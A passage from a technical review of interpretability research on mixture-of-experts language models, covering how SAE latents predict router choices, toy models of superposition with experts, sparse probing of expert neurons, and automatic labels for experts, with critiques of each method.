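| Information given to the classifier | OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
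| --- | --- | --- |
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Largest coordinates of the residual stream | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Largest principal components | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| Active SAE latents | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The coordinates and principal components also describe the same activations. For these, the researchers kept only as many values per token as the SAE has active latents (32 for OLMoE and 128 for gpt-oss-20b). The latents can't contain information that the activations lack, so their advantage is that they describe routing more compactly. The table also shows that the current token predicts much more of the routing in OLMoE than in gpt-oss-20b, at least in these layers.

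The figure of 0.73 is higher than the average for gpt-oss-20b, which is about 0.65. The scores in layers 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 were 0.569, 0.702, 0.730, 0.439 and 0.789. In layer 4, the current and previous token alone gave 0.535. In layer 16, the largest coordinates of the residual stream did better than the latents, with 0.559. The SAE for that layer was the least accurate of the five and left 19% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so a poor dictionary may be the cause of the latents' low score there.

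The results below therefore depend on the quality of the SAEs. For OLMoE, Lasy and colleagues trained four TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on activations from 100 million tokens. The unexplained variance rose from 0.7% in layer 3 to 22% in layer 15. For gpt-oss-20b, they used publicly available SAEs with 131,072 latents. Few latents were dead in either set of SAEs.

They also limited how many active latents the classifier could use for each token. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, macro-F1 was 0.185 with one latent, 0.434 with 16 and 0.730 with all 128. They interpret this as a sign that routing depends on several distinct concepts, as superposed specialization predicts. This is weak evidence for that hypothesis, because a classifier would also improve with more latents if an expert specialized in a single subject. An expert devoted to chemistry, for example, would respond to latents for elements,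 reactions and laboratory equipment.

### Choosing the latents for each expert

The next step is to find the latents that support the selection of a particular expert. Lasy and colleagues define the routing margin of expert j as

m_j(x) = h_j(x) − τ_j(x),

where h_j is the expert's score and τ_j is the k-th highest score among the other experts. The router selects the expert if its margin is positive. They then estimate how much latent i adds to the margin:

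c_ij = z_i (d_i · ∇m_j),

where z_i is the strength of the latent, d_i is its dictionary direction and ∇m_j is the gradient, which gives the change in the margin for a small change in each coordinate of the activation. Removing the latent should lower the margin by about c_ij.

In the four-expert example of the layer equation, the token x = (2, 1) gives A, B, C and D scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the router selects A and B. B's margin is its score minus the second-highest score among the other experts, which is C's 0, so the margin is 1. Suppose a latent with the direction (0, 1) is active with strength 1. The gradient of B's margin is B's router vector minus C's, or (−0.5, 2), so the latent contributes 2 to the margin. Removing it should lower the margin from 1 to −1. The router's choice changes as predicted: x becomes (2, 0), and the router selects C instead of B.

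The estimate for A is wrong. A's margin is 2 and the latent contributes 1, so the estimated margin without the latent is 1. The actual margin stays at 2, because B falls below C and now sets the threshold for A. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the estimate also leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error. In real models, the attention block between the SAE's input and the router adds more error, because it is nonlinear and a gradient only approximates it.

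For each latent and expert, the researchers average the latent's positive contributions over the tokens for which the router selects that expert, then subtract the average over the remaining tokens. The subtraction discounts latents that push every token towards an expert, since these would not explain why the router selects it for some tokens and not others. The researchers assign each latent to at most one expert, giving preference to the highest score, and rank each expert's latents. They use the top 20 to test their hypothesis and the top 45 to write descriptions.

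This ranking predicted routing better than two simpler ones in all five layers tested in gpt-oss-20b. One alternative compared a latent's average activation with and without the expert. The other measured the angle between the latent's direction and the expert's router vector. It did poorly when the list was short, probably because the angle doesn't reflect how often or how strongly a latent is active. Predictions improved only slowly once the list had about 50 latents, which suggests that many latents carry overlapping information about routing.

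### From latents to a description

For each latent on an expert's list, RouterInterp collects two sets of passages in which the latent is active, one where the router selects the expert and one where it does not. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads both sets and writes one description of the expert, merging latents that show the same pattern.

The description of a randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b lists four contexts: words for injuries and medical conditions, code and other technical writing, the final pieces of brand names and technical terms, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors.

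To test a description, a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads it with 100 passages and judges whether each passage contains a highlighted token that fits the description. The router selected the expert for at least one token in 15 of the passages and for none in the other 85. Answering yes every time would give an F1 score of 0.26.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
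| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Description from passages where the expert's output is largest | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp description | 0.492 | 0.602 |

RouterInterp scores about 65% higher than the token list on gpt-oss-20b, but the token list is a weak baseline that does little better than answering yes every time. Descriptions that a language model wrote from frequent token pairs or from whole passages are a stronger baseline. Both scored 0.417, so using latents improves the score by about 18%. The headline gain also varies between versions of the work. One conference abstract by Lasy and colleagues gives 57%, and another gives 77%.

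The method in the table's second row scored above 0.8 for most experts in an earlier test by its developers. Half of the passages in that test were positive, so answering yes every time would have scored 0.67. The scorer also accepted looser matches. Those scores therefore can't be compared directly with the ones in the table.

Even the best descriptions are only partly accurate. In a version with 64 active latents per token, the model matched passages to experts with a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. The test may also be easier than predicting routing token by token, because its negative passages are ones in which no token goes to the expert. If each token had an independent 12.5% chance of going to an expert, only 1.4% of 32-token passages would lack that expert. Passages that lack it are therefore likely to be unusual for it, perhaps because they are in a different style or language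 throughout.

A small check with people supports using a language model as the judge. On 150 examples, two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time, and the model agreed with them 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced routing to the geometry of hidden states and concluded that specialization patterns are hard for people to interpret. The descriptions qualify that conclusion, because people can describe some of what leads the router to choose an expert, provided the description may list several unrelated things.

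### Do an expert's latents share a topic?

The prompt allows the language model to list separate patterns, so a long description doesn't prove that an expert is mixed. Lasy and colleagues therefore tested their hypothesis by counting topics. They took the 20 highest-ranked latents of each expert and had a language model describe each latent on its own. A text-embedding model converted the descriptions into vectors, giving similar vectors to descriptions with similar meanings, and the k-means algorithm sorted the vectors into about 50 clusters. The researchers then counted how many clusters each expert's 20 latents occupied.

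If every expert had a single domain, they argue, the count would be 1. If every latent had its own topic, it would be 20. They also calculated what random assignment would give. With K clusters of equal size and n latents, the expected number of occupied clusters is

K (1 − (1 − 1/K)^n).

The term (1 − 1/K)^n is the probability that all n latents miss a given cluster. For K = 50 and n = 20, it is 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so about a third of the 50 clusters (16.6) should be occupied.

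The measured averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, the deepest layers the researchers examined. Both are about two-thirds of the way from 1 to 16.6. An expert whose best predictors come from eleven topics does not have one narrow domain. But its latents share topics more often than they would if latents were assigned at random to equal clusters, so the router seems to send some related features to the same expert.

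### How much the count depends on the method

An expert's count depends partly on the number of clusters. With 10 clusters, no expert could have a count above 10, and random assignment would give 8.8. With 200 clusters, random assignment would give 19.1. Lasy and colleagues chose about 50 based on the silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how well clusters separate. This is reasonable, but it doesn't ensure that a cluster is as broad as a domain. If medical text covers four clusters, an expert that handled only medical text would have a count of 4.

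The comparison with 16.6 is less secure than the rejection of 1, because 16.6 was calculated for clusters of equal size. If five large clusters held 70% of the latents and the other 45 shared the rest equally, random assignment would give about 10.4. That is slightly below the measured averages, so the apparent coherence would disappear. Shuffling the actual latents among the experts and counting again would give a better baseline.

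The text embeddings introduce a different problem, because they compare descriptions rather than the latents' behaviour. Two latents that behave similarly can receive differently worded descriptions and end up in separate clusters. Embeddings may also miss a shared function. In the randomly chosen expert above, the latent for injuries responded to pieces of words such as "bruis" and "haemat", and another latent responded to the final pieces of brand names. This expert may help to assemble words from their pieces, but a comparison by topic would still count injuries and brand names as unrelated.

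The rule that each latent belongs to at most one expert could also raise the count. The router in gpt-oss-20b selects four experts per token, so a chemistry latent may support several of them. If two experts both specialised in chemistry, the rule would divide the chemistry latents between them, and latents from other topics could fill the remaining places on their lists. Both would then look more mixed than they are. The rule could also lower the count, since a latent for common punctuation can appear on only one list even if it supports many experts. With this rule, the test measures only what distinguishes experts from each other, rather than everything an expert responds to.

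The count also weights all 20 latents equally. An expert could receive most of its tokens because of three chemistry latents and still have a high count if the other 17 came from scattered topics. Running the same procedure on a classifier for a known domain, such as medical text, would show how much this matters. That classifier's best latents would probably also fall into several clusters, and their count would be a more realistic benchmark than 1.

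None of these problems seems large enough to turn a single narrow domain into eleven clusters. An expert with one main domain and many minor roles is harder to rule out.

### What the partial coherence means for the interference argument

If the random baseline is right, the result also counts against the proposed cause of superposed specialization. Features from the same topic tend to occur together, so a router that minimized interference would spread them over different experts. Each expert's latents would then occupy at least as many clusters as under random assignment, but the measured counts are lower. The experts could still be mixed for other reasons, such as load balancing or a shared function.

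Topic is only a rough proxy for co-occurrence, so the cluster test can't settle whether the interference argument is correct. A direct test would compare how often two latents of the same expert are active on the same token with how often two latents of different experts are.

Lasy and colleagues also discuss other researchers' results that seem to favour domain experts. Models have kept most of their coding ability after losing half of their experts, some experts respond mainly to particular languages, and switching off a small set of experts can change whether a model refuses unsafe requests. They reply, fairly, that these results show that an expert takes part in a task, not that it does nothing else. They add that even if an expert is often active on Spanish text, Spanish would be only a small fraction of its work. The cluster test can't support this claim, because it counts latents and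 not the share of the expert's tokens that each latent brings.

### Paths and separate dictionaries

Experts that each process a mix of unrelated content can still form sequences that are specific to a meaning. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) examines the sequence of experts, or path, that processes each token in layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. On about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, tokens with an identical path often had related meanings. One path grouped "cholesterol" and "sugar" with the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids. These are selected examples, and paths should be more specific than experts simply because there are far more of them. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, about 35 trillion paths are possible even when counting only the top-scoring expert in each layer. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) still describes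 the interpretation of individual experts as debated.

In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) built a dictionary of each expert's outputs for one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, with 512 latents for each of the 128 experts. For each token, they used only the dictionaries of the eight selected experts. These explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs. Randomly reassigning the dictionaries among the experts for every sequence lowered this to 38.7%. A control with the same number of latents, arranged by the experts' rank in the router's scores, reached 48.1%.

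The outputs of different experts therefore have different structure, but this need not reflect meaning. An expert in this model has 704 neurons and writes to a space of 2,816 dimensions, so its outputs can span at most a quarter of those dimensions. Knowing which expert produced an output is enough to know which subspace it lies in. Bistras and Johnson suggest that separate dictionaries could test superposed specialization, but they have not yet interpreted the latents. Zhuo and colleagues did interpret latents of the layer's output in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found that the experts were specialized at a finer level than conventional domain labels.

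### Specialization during training

All of these measurements come from finished models, and Lasy and colleagues name studying training checkpoints as a next step. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studies them with a measure called the Semantic Specialization Index. The index uses SAE features to measure how far a model's experts specialize by meaning. Researchers can use it to track specialization during training and compare it with how well the model predicts text.

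The index changed direction at least once during training, so specialization did not keep increasing as models improved. The researchers suggest that there may be an optimal degree of specialization. If so, low specialization in a finished model would not necessarily mean that its router had failed to learn.

The evidence for an optimal degree of specialization is indirect, because other things also change during training, including the hidden states and the balance of load among experts. Either of these could change the index even if specialization had no effect on the model's quality. A stronger test would train otherwise identical models to different degrees of specialization and compare their prediction errors.

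## Why routing might reduce superposition: a toy model

An expert that serves many topics could still represent each of its features cleanly. It only handles the inputs that the router sends it, and if those contain fewer features, fewer have to share the expert's dimensions, so there is less need for superposition. Researchers can't check this directly in a language model because nobody has a complete list of its features, so they have studied the question in toy networks, where they choose the features themselves.

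### The dense toy

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values and then recover it. The input x has n entries, one per feature. Each entry is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where h has only m entries, fewer than n, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Column W_i of the matrix is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimizes Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i.

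An active feature j adds W_i · W_j times its value to the output for feature i, before the bias and the ReLU. For i ≠ j, this is interference. Elhage and colleagues measure how much feature i shares its direction with the others as

Σ (Ŵ_i · W_j)², summed over all j ≠ i,

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. The overlap is 0 if the feature has its direction to itself. If it is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as feature i does.

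Without the ReLU, the network never benefits from representing more than m features. The ReLU removes negative interference, so superposition can lower the loss. Consider two equally important features and one dimension, with each feature active with probability p = 1 − S. The network can use the dimension for one feature and the bias to output the other's average value, for an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can represent the features in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], without a bias. It then makes errors only when both features are active, and the expected loss is p²/3. The second loss is lower when p is below 4/7, so the better choice of W changes abruptly there.

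Elhage and colleagues call such a jump a phase change. They found sharp transitions in trained networks when they varied the probability p from 1 to 0.01 and the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10.

A network of fixed size that avoids superposition may perform much worse than one that uses it. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, analyzed a nearly identical network that raises each output to an odd power r instead of applying a ReLU. Without superposition, the largest possible reduction in loss is proportional to pm. With superposition and very rare features, the reduction is proportional to pm^r. For r = 3 and m = 10, that is 10p without superposition and 1,000p with it, apart from constants that the proof does not determine.

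### The argument from computation

Elhage and colleagues point out that this trade-off depends on what limits the network. A dense layer computes every neuron for every token, even neurons for rare features, so sharing neurons among those features saves computation. In an MoE layer, neurons for German don't need to run on French text, so the model can have more neurons with the same computation per token.

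If a network spent computation only on neurons that activate, it could split each polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones without using more computation. Elhage and colleagues consider this extreme case too optimistic because an expert's neurons have to run as a block, but they still expect MoE models to have less superposition than dense ones.

For example, a dense network with two dimensions and no bias can represent four features as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Features 1 and 2 point in opposite directions, as do features 3 and 4, so each feature has an overlap of 1.

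Now suppose expert A represents only features 1 and 2, and expert B only features 3 and 4. The router vectors are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and the router selects one expert with a gate weight of 1. If each expert has two dimensions, its features can be at right angles and have an overlap of 0. If each expert has only one dimension, its features must point in opposite directions, and the overlap is still 1. The errors in the table are sums of squared differences.

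| Input | Dense, 2 dimensions | Two experts with 2 dimensions each | Two experts with 1 dimension each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | exact | exact | exact |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0), error 2 | exact | (0, 0, 0, 0), error 2 |
| (1, 0, 0.5, 0) | exact | (1, 0, 0, 0), error 0.25 | (1, 0, 0, 0), error 0.25 |

The two-dimensional experts remove the interference between features 1 and 2. They have four dimensions in total, but the network still uses only two for any input. The one-dimensional experts have two dimensions in total and remove no interference, because each has half the features and half the dimensions of the dense network. The dense network is in effect these two small experts, both running on every input.

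The last row shows a drawback of routing. The router selects A because feature 1 is stronger, and the network loses feature 3. Routing works best when all the features in an input belong to the same expert.

### Training the toy with experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained MoE versions of this toy model. Each expert e is an autoencoder with its own matrix W^(e), and a linear router selects the top k experts from the input x. They used synthetic data with independent features whose importance was either equal or exponentially decreasing, and they trained without a load-balancing loss.

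They also measured superposition separately in each expert. The length of W_i^(e) shows whether expert e represents feature i, and a superposition score shows how much the feature interferes with others in that expert. A feature can be monosemantic in one expert, share its direction in another and be absent from a third, which a single score for the whole network would hide.

Their main finding is that networks with sparser routing represented features more monosemantically. They attribute this to each feature competing only with the other features assigned to the same expert. However, most of their experiments used k = 1, which makes routing sparsity 1 divided by the number of experts. These experiments therefore can't separate the effect of a lower ratio from the effect of having more experts.

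In one comparison, they gave the dense and MoE networks the same total number of hidden dimensions and trained them on 100 equally important features:

| Network | Experts | Active experts | Dimensions per expert | Total dimensions | Dimensions used per input | Routing sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | – | – | – | 20 | 20 | – |
| MoE | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |
| MoE | 10 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 |
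| MoE | 20 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |

Each network has 2,000 weights in its W matrices. The router adds 100 weights per expert, which comes to another 2,000 in the network with 20 experts.

The dense network had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, averaged over five runs. The gap between it and the MoE networks narrowed as the number of experts increased. Routing sparsity can't explain the narrowing, because it was almost the same in all three MoE networks.

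Chaudhari and colleagues describe the losses as comparable and suggest that sparse routing can make models more interpretable without sacrificing performance. In their comparison, however, the MoE networks performed somewhat worse than a dense network of the same total size. It is also unclear how much of the reduction in superposition comes from features that the MoE networks failed to represent, since dropping a feature lowers the overlap of the others. But the MoE networks used only four or five dimensions per input, while the dense network used 20. A dense network with five dimensions would better test the argument from computation, and the MoE networks might well outperform it.

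### No abrupt transition

The toy MoE models did not show the phase change seen in dense ones. Even with only two experts, making features rarer or changing their importance did not produce a sudden switch between ignoring a feature, sharing its direction and giving it its own dimension. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that monosemantic and polysemantic arrangements have similar losses in MoE networks, so training doesn't consistently settle on one of them.

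Training difficulties could also explain the result. The researchers trained ten networks for each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss, but the losses still varied irregularly between neighbouring settings, especially with many experts. They attribute this to MoE training being unstable. The best possible networks might therefore change abruptly even if the trained ones do not.

Chaudhari and colleagues also show that a toy MoE could in principle avoid superposition altogether. If each input has at most *a* active features and each expert has at least *a* dimensions, a network with a separate expert for every set of *a* features could give each feature in the set its own dimension. This is impractical because it requires too many experts. With 20 features and at most five active, the network would need 15,504 experts, and with 100 features and at most ten active, about 17 trillion.

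### Specialization by features

Chaudhari and colleagues define specialization in terms of both the router and the expert's weights. An expert occupies a feature if the router selects that expert when only that feature is active. With k = 1, the feature's strength doesn't affect which expert is selected, because multiplying x by a positive number multiplies every expert's score by the same factor. An expert is specialized if it occupies certain features and represents them relatively monosemantically.

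They tested how this depends on the router's initial weights in networks with 20 features and four experts of five dimensions each. When they started each expert's router vector on one of the four most important features, each expert represented only that feature monosemantically. They then assigned the first expert the five most important features, the second expert the next five, and so on. The first expert represented four of its five features monosemantically, but the others represented none of theirs that way. When they divided the features among the experts at random, each expert monosemantically represented only the most important feature or few features in its group.

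In these networks S was 0.1, so each feature was active in about 90% of inputs. A dense toy model also has little or no superposition when features are this common, and represents the m most important ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the starting weights determine which features an expert represents than that routing reduces superposition.

A larger experiment used 100 features and ten experts with ten dimensions each. The researchers trained 100 networks with standard random initialization and another 100 in which each expert's router vector started out aligned with an assigned group of features, giving 1,000 experts of each kind.

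| Monosemantic features in the expert | Experts, random start | Experts, assigned start | Expert selected when only those features are active, random start | Same, assigned start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 461 | 335 | – | – |
| 1 | 387 | 382 | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 138 | 227 | 96% | 100% |
| 3 or more | 14 | 56 | 100% | 100% |

The features an expert represented monosemantically therefore closely matched the features it occupied, and with an assigned start they matched perfectly. But most experts had few monosemantic features, with an average of about 0.7 for a random start and 1.0 for an assigned start. These networks had 100 dimensions in total for 100 features, so an ideal division would have given each expert ten.

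The results for inputs with several active features suggest a reason. With an assigned start, an expert with one monosemantic feature received only 24% of the inputs that contained that feature. The other 76% went to other experts, which also had to represent the feature to recover it. Routing reduces competition only if it keeps features away from the other experts, and with k = 1 it cannot do this when an input contains features from several groups.

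The starting weights also affected the loss. With two features and three one-dimensional experts, one network sent every input to the same expert and had a loss of 0.08. An otherwise identical network used all three experts and had a loss of 0.025.

Developers can't assign features to experts this way in a language model because they don't know the feature directions in advance. According to *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (2022), MoE training widely uses a router that starts at zero, which gives the experts roughly equal loads at first. In theory, experts can still specialize from a random start. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) analyzes data that fall into hidden clusters. Small random differences between the experts determine which cluster each one begins to learn, and the router then learns to recognize the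 clusters from what the experts have learned. The proof assumes clear clusters, but the independent features in the toy model don't form them.

### Differences from language models

The toy model is also limited in what it can show about specialization by topic, because its features are independent. Chaudhari and colleagues write that experts organize around coherent combinations of features when initialized appropriately. But the toy model's features have no meaning and don't tend to occur together, so "coherent" can only refer to the group assigned at the start, and a random group served just as well as a basis for specialization.

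Features in language do occur together, though nobody knows the full distribution. Elhage and colleagues found that their dense toy model tended to assign orthogonal directions to features that occur together and to let features that rarely coincide interfere. A router might similarly group unrelated features because they seldom interfere, as Lasy and colleagues argue. An expert could then serve many topics with little harmful interference.

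Most mixture-of-experts language models also select several experts per token. The inputs that reach an expert then no longer form a single cone-shaped region, so the toy model's definition of occupying a feature may not carry over. Because the selected experts all write to the same coordinates, features that are separate inside two experts can overlap again in the layer's output.

The toy model also has no attention, and it learns to copy its input instead of predicting text. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not extend naturally to larger models. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (*The Expert Strikes Back*, 2026) say it is an open question whether the toy model's trend holds in large language models, and they tested it by training probes on the neurons of experts in real models.

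## Concepts and neurons inside trained experts

Herbst and colleagues tested how cleanly six MoE models and six dense ones represent features by choosing concepts in advance and measuring how many neurons it takes to recognize each one. Single neurons inside experts recognized the concepts better than single neurons in dense layers, as the toy models would predict, but part of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the experts and tokens.

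### k-sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict whether a token has some property, such as being a verb. A k-sparse probe can use only k neurons. (This k is unrelated to the number of experts the router selects.) To choose them, Herbst and colleagues calculate for each neuron j

a_j = |mean of h_j on tokens with the concept − mean of h_j on tokens without it|,

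where h_j is the neuron's activation. They keep the k neurons with the largest differences and train a logistic regression on them.

Suppose a text has equal numbers of verbs, digits and other tokens. Neuron 1 is active on both verbs and digits, and neuron 2 only on digits. A probe for verbs that uses neuron 1 alone (k = 1) finds every verb but also accepts every digit, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is 0.67. A probe that uses both neurons can use neuron 2 to exclude the digits and make no errors. A large improvement in F1 from k = 1 to higher values is therefore a sign that the concept shares its neurons with others.

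A high score at k = 1 does not prove that a neuron is monosemantic. A neuron that responds to both closing brackets and spice names would appear to detect only closing brackets if the test text contained few spice names.

The researchers used 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 related to LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), 20 related to computer code, and 10 properties of text such as "all digits" or "starts with a capital letter". Almost all describe grammar, notation or spelling, and none is a subject such as chemistry or law, so the results provide little evidence about features of meaning.

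For each concept, the study used 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. Probes with k = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 were trained on three quarters of the tokens and evaluated by F1 on the rest. The study probed every layer in dense models and every expert in every layer in MoE models, keeping only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. The reported results are from the best layer or expert for each concept and each value of k.

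### Expert neurons and dense neurons

Herbst and colleagues compared MoE models with dense models that have a similar number of active parameters. The MoE models scored higher on nearly every concept in all four groups. The gap was largest at k = 1, where the best experts were often close to their highest score, while the dense models needed more neurons to catch up. The dense models' scores also varied more from concept to concept.

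Such an advantage could come from MoE models having more parameters in total, so the researchers compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family. Both have about the same total number of parameters, but OLMo-7B uses about seven times as many for each token. OLMoE still scored clearly higher.

They also found that models with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, scored higher than the dense models but noticeably lower than sparser models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B. They conclude that neurons become more monosemantic as routing becomes sparser, and suggest that the industry's move towards sparser routing is making models easier to interpret.

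Six MoE models are too few to separate the effect of routing sparsity from the effects of their other differences. Mixtral has the fewest and largest experts of the six, and its developers trained it on different data. The researchers also ran Mixtral with its weights rounded to 8 bits, but ran the other models at 16 bits.

### Is the comparison fair?

The MoE models had far more candidates, and the highest score tends to rise with the number of candidates. The counts below are based on the configurations that Herbst and colleagues list.

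| Model | Routing sparsity | Layers or experts to choose from | Neurons in them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 352,256 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 3,670,016 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.125 | 768 | 2,211,840 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.063 | 6,144 | 4,718,592 |

If every candidate had a true F1 of 0.80 for a concept, and random measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 32 candidates would score about 0.86 on average, the best of 1,024 about 0.90 and the best of 6,144 about 0.91. The number of candidates rises as routing becomes sparser, so this inflation from choosing the best candidate could produce part of the trend across MoE models. The researchers describe only training and test tokens, with no third set for choosing the best candidate, so their procedure doesn't seem to prevent it.

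Random error is also larger for experts because each is tested on fewer tokens. If the load were even, an OLMoE expert would receive 625 of the 5,000 tokens, with about 156 of those used for testing. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would have about 78 test tokens, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer.

The filter can distort the scores in another way. The 5,000 tokens are balanced at first, but the router doesn't choose tokens at random. If it sends an expert 45% of the tokens with a concept and 5% of those without it, the expert keeps 1,125 tokens with the concept and 125 without, so 90% are positive. A probe that ignores the neurons and always answers yes then has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1. Its score is

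F1 = 2 × 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.95.

On a balanced set, the same probe would score only 0.67. Choosing the best expert for each concept makes the problem worse, because it favours experts whose tokens are mostly positive examples. The probe would also score as well with one neuron as with 64, which is the pattern the researchers interpret as monosemanticity.

Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter, and they deliberately kept only routed tokens to measure what the expert itself represents. But they don't report rebalancing the tokens afterwards, or the score of a probe that always predicts the concept is present. Recall is also measured only on routed tokens, so in the example an expert could have perfect recall even though 55% of the tokens with the concept were not routed to it.

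This makes the size of the advantage uncertain, but it doesn't show that the advantage is false. The advantage was consistent across many concepts, and neuron count alone doesn't explain why Mixtral trails sparser models, since Mixtral has more neurons than OLMo-7B, OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. A fairer test would rebalance the tokens for each expert, test the dense model on the same tokens, and split its layers into as many blocks of neurons as the MoE model has experts. Other researchers could run this test, because *MoE analysis* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) includes the probing results for all 12 models and instructions for reproducing the figures.

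### Labels for whole experts

An expert as a whole might have a role that a short phrase can describe if each of its neurons responds to one concept and the router sends it related tokens. Herbst and colleagues tested this idea by using automatic interpretation on whole experts. Whether the router sends each expert related tokens is disputed, since Lasy and colleagues found that the features that predict when an expert is selected come from many topics.

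They began by finding text on which an expert has a large effect. Selection by the router is not enough, because a selected expert can still produce an output close to zero. They therefore measured the length of the vector that the expert adds to the residual stream,

g_j(x) ‖E_j(x)‖,

and gave each 32-token passage the highest value among its tokens. From 2 million tokens of text, they kept the 40 highest-scoring passages for each expert. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read 20 of them and wrote a description of 3 to 12 words. It also saw which words the expert made more likely at its strongest moments. The same model then tested the description on 10 other passages for that expert and 10 for other experts in the layer.

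The researchers labelled all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B, roughly 1,100 in all. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B were often above 0.9. The experts' roles changed with depth. Many experts in early layers completed words from their pieces, such as the endings of chemical names. Experts in middle layers often handled grammar, while some in later layers dealt with a particular subject or with formatting. One expert in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

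These scores are high partly because the test is easy, and the same method did much worse in Lasy and colleagues' stricter test. The labels also describe only the extremes of an expert's behaviour. An average OLMoE expert would process 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, but its label is based on a few dozen passages.

Some labels are so broad that they hardly distinguish one expert from another. In layer 4 of ERNIE, for example, the label for expert 32 covers word fragments in technical terms, web addresses and proper nouns, and the label for expert 60 covers word fragments in proper nouns, scientific terms and identifiers. Many other labels in that layer are similar.

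Other labels failed because they were too narrow. For one expert in layer 11 of OLMoE, 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", and its label was about completing abbreviations. The label did not cover cases in which the expert completed "An" to "Answers" or "j" to "jungle", as well as file paths and web addresses. It had perfect precision but a recall of 0.3, giving an F1 of 0.46. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B was active in explanations of all kinds, but references to Socrates and Murphy's law led to a label about philosophical and legal propositions.

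### Testing the labels on new sentences

A label should also predict what an expert does in sentences written to fit the label. Herbst and colleagues chose 10 random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had Gemini write 20 cases for each expert's label. They checked all 600 cases by hand. Each case has a trigger word and a target word, and they expected the expert to be active on the trigger and to promote the target. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

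They measured the effect with direct logit attribution. A language model computes a score for each possible next word from the final residual stream, which is a sum of the outputs of all the earlier components. It is therefore possible to calculate approximately how much an expert's output v adds to the score of word t:

A = LN(v) · u_t,

where u_t is the vector that the model uses to score the word and LN is a linear approximation of the final normalization. The researchers ranked the 64 experts in the layer by this contribution.

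In most cases, the expert ranked first or among the top eight. In 80% of the cases written for other experts in its layer, the router did not select it. The first result confirms that the labels often predict where an expert is active. But first place is much better evidence than a place in the top eight, because OLMoE selects only eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute exactly zero, so any selected expert with a positive contribution is in the top eight.

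The 80% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems if it refers to the trigger word, as the set-up suggests. With an even load, the router does not select any given OLMoE expert on 87.5% of tokens, so an expert unrelated to the sentences would also be absent at least 80% of the time.

Herbst and colleagues call their attribution evidence causal, but it is weaker than evidence from ablation, in which researchers switch a component off and see what changes. Attribution measures only the expert's direct effect on the final scores. Later layers may amplify the expert's output, cancel it or use it for something else, which matters most for the experts from layer 4 of a 16-layer model. Other components might supply the same word if the expert were missing.

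### Topics or tasks?

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks rather than in broad subjects or individual tokens. In their example, expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE promotes the closing brackets of LaTeX formulas. This expert works within one subject area, but its function there seems precise.

To support the claim without relying on labels, they compared the words each expert receives and promotes with the average for its layer. They grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters of similar words, using between 10 and 5,000 clusters. If P is the expert's distribution over the clusters, Q is the average for the layer and M is the midpoint of the two, the specialization score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

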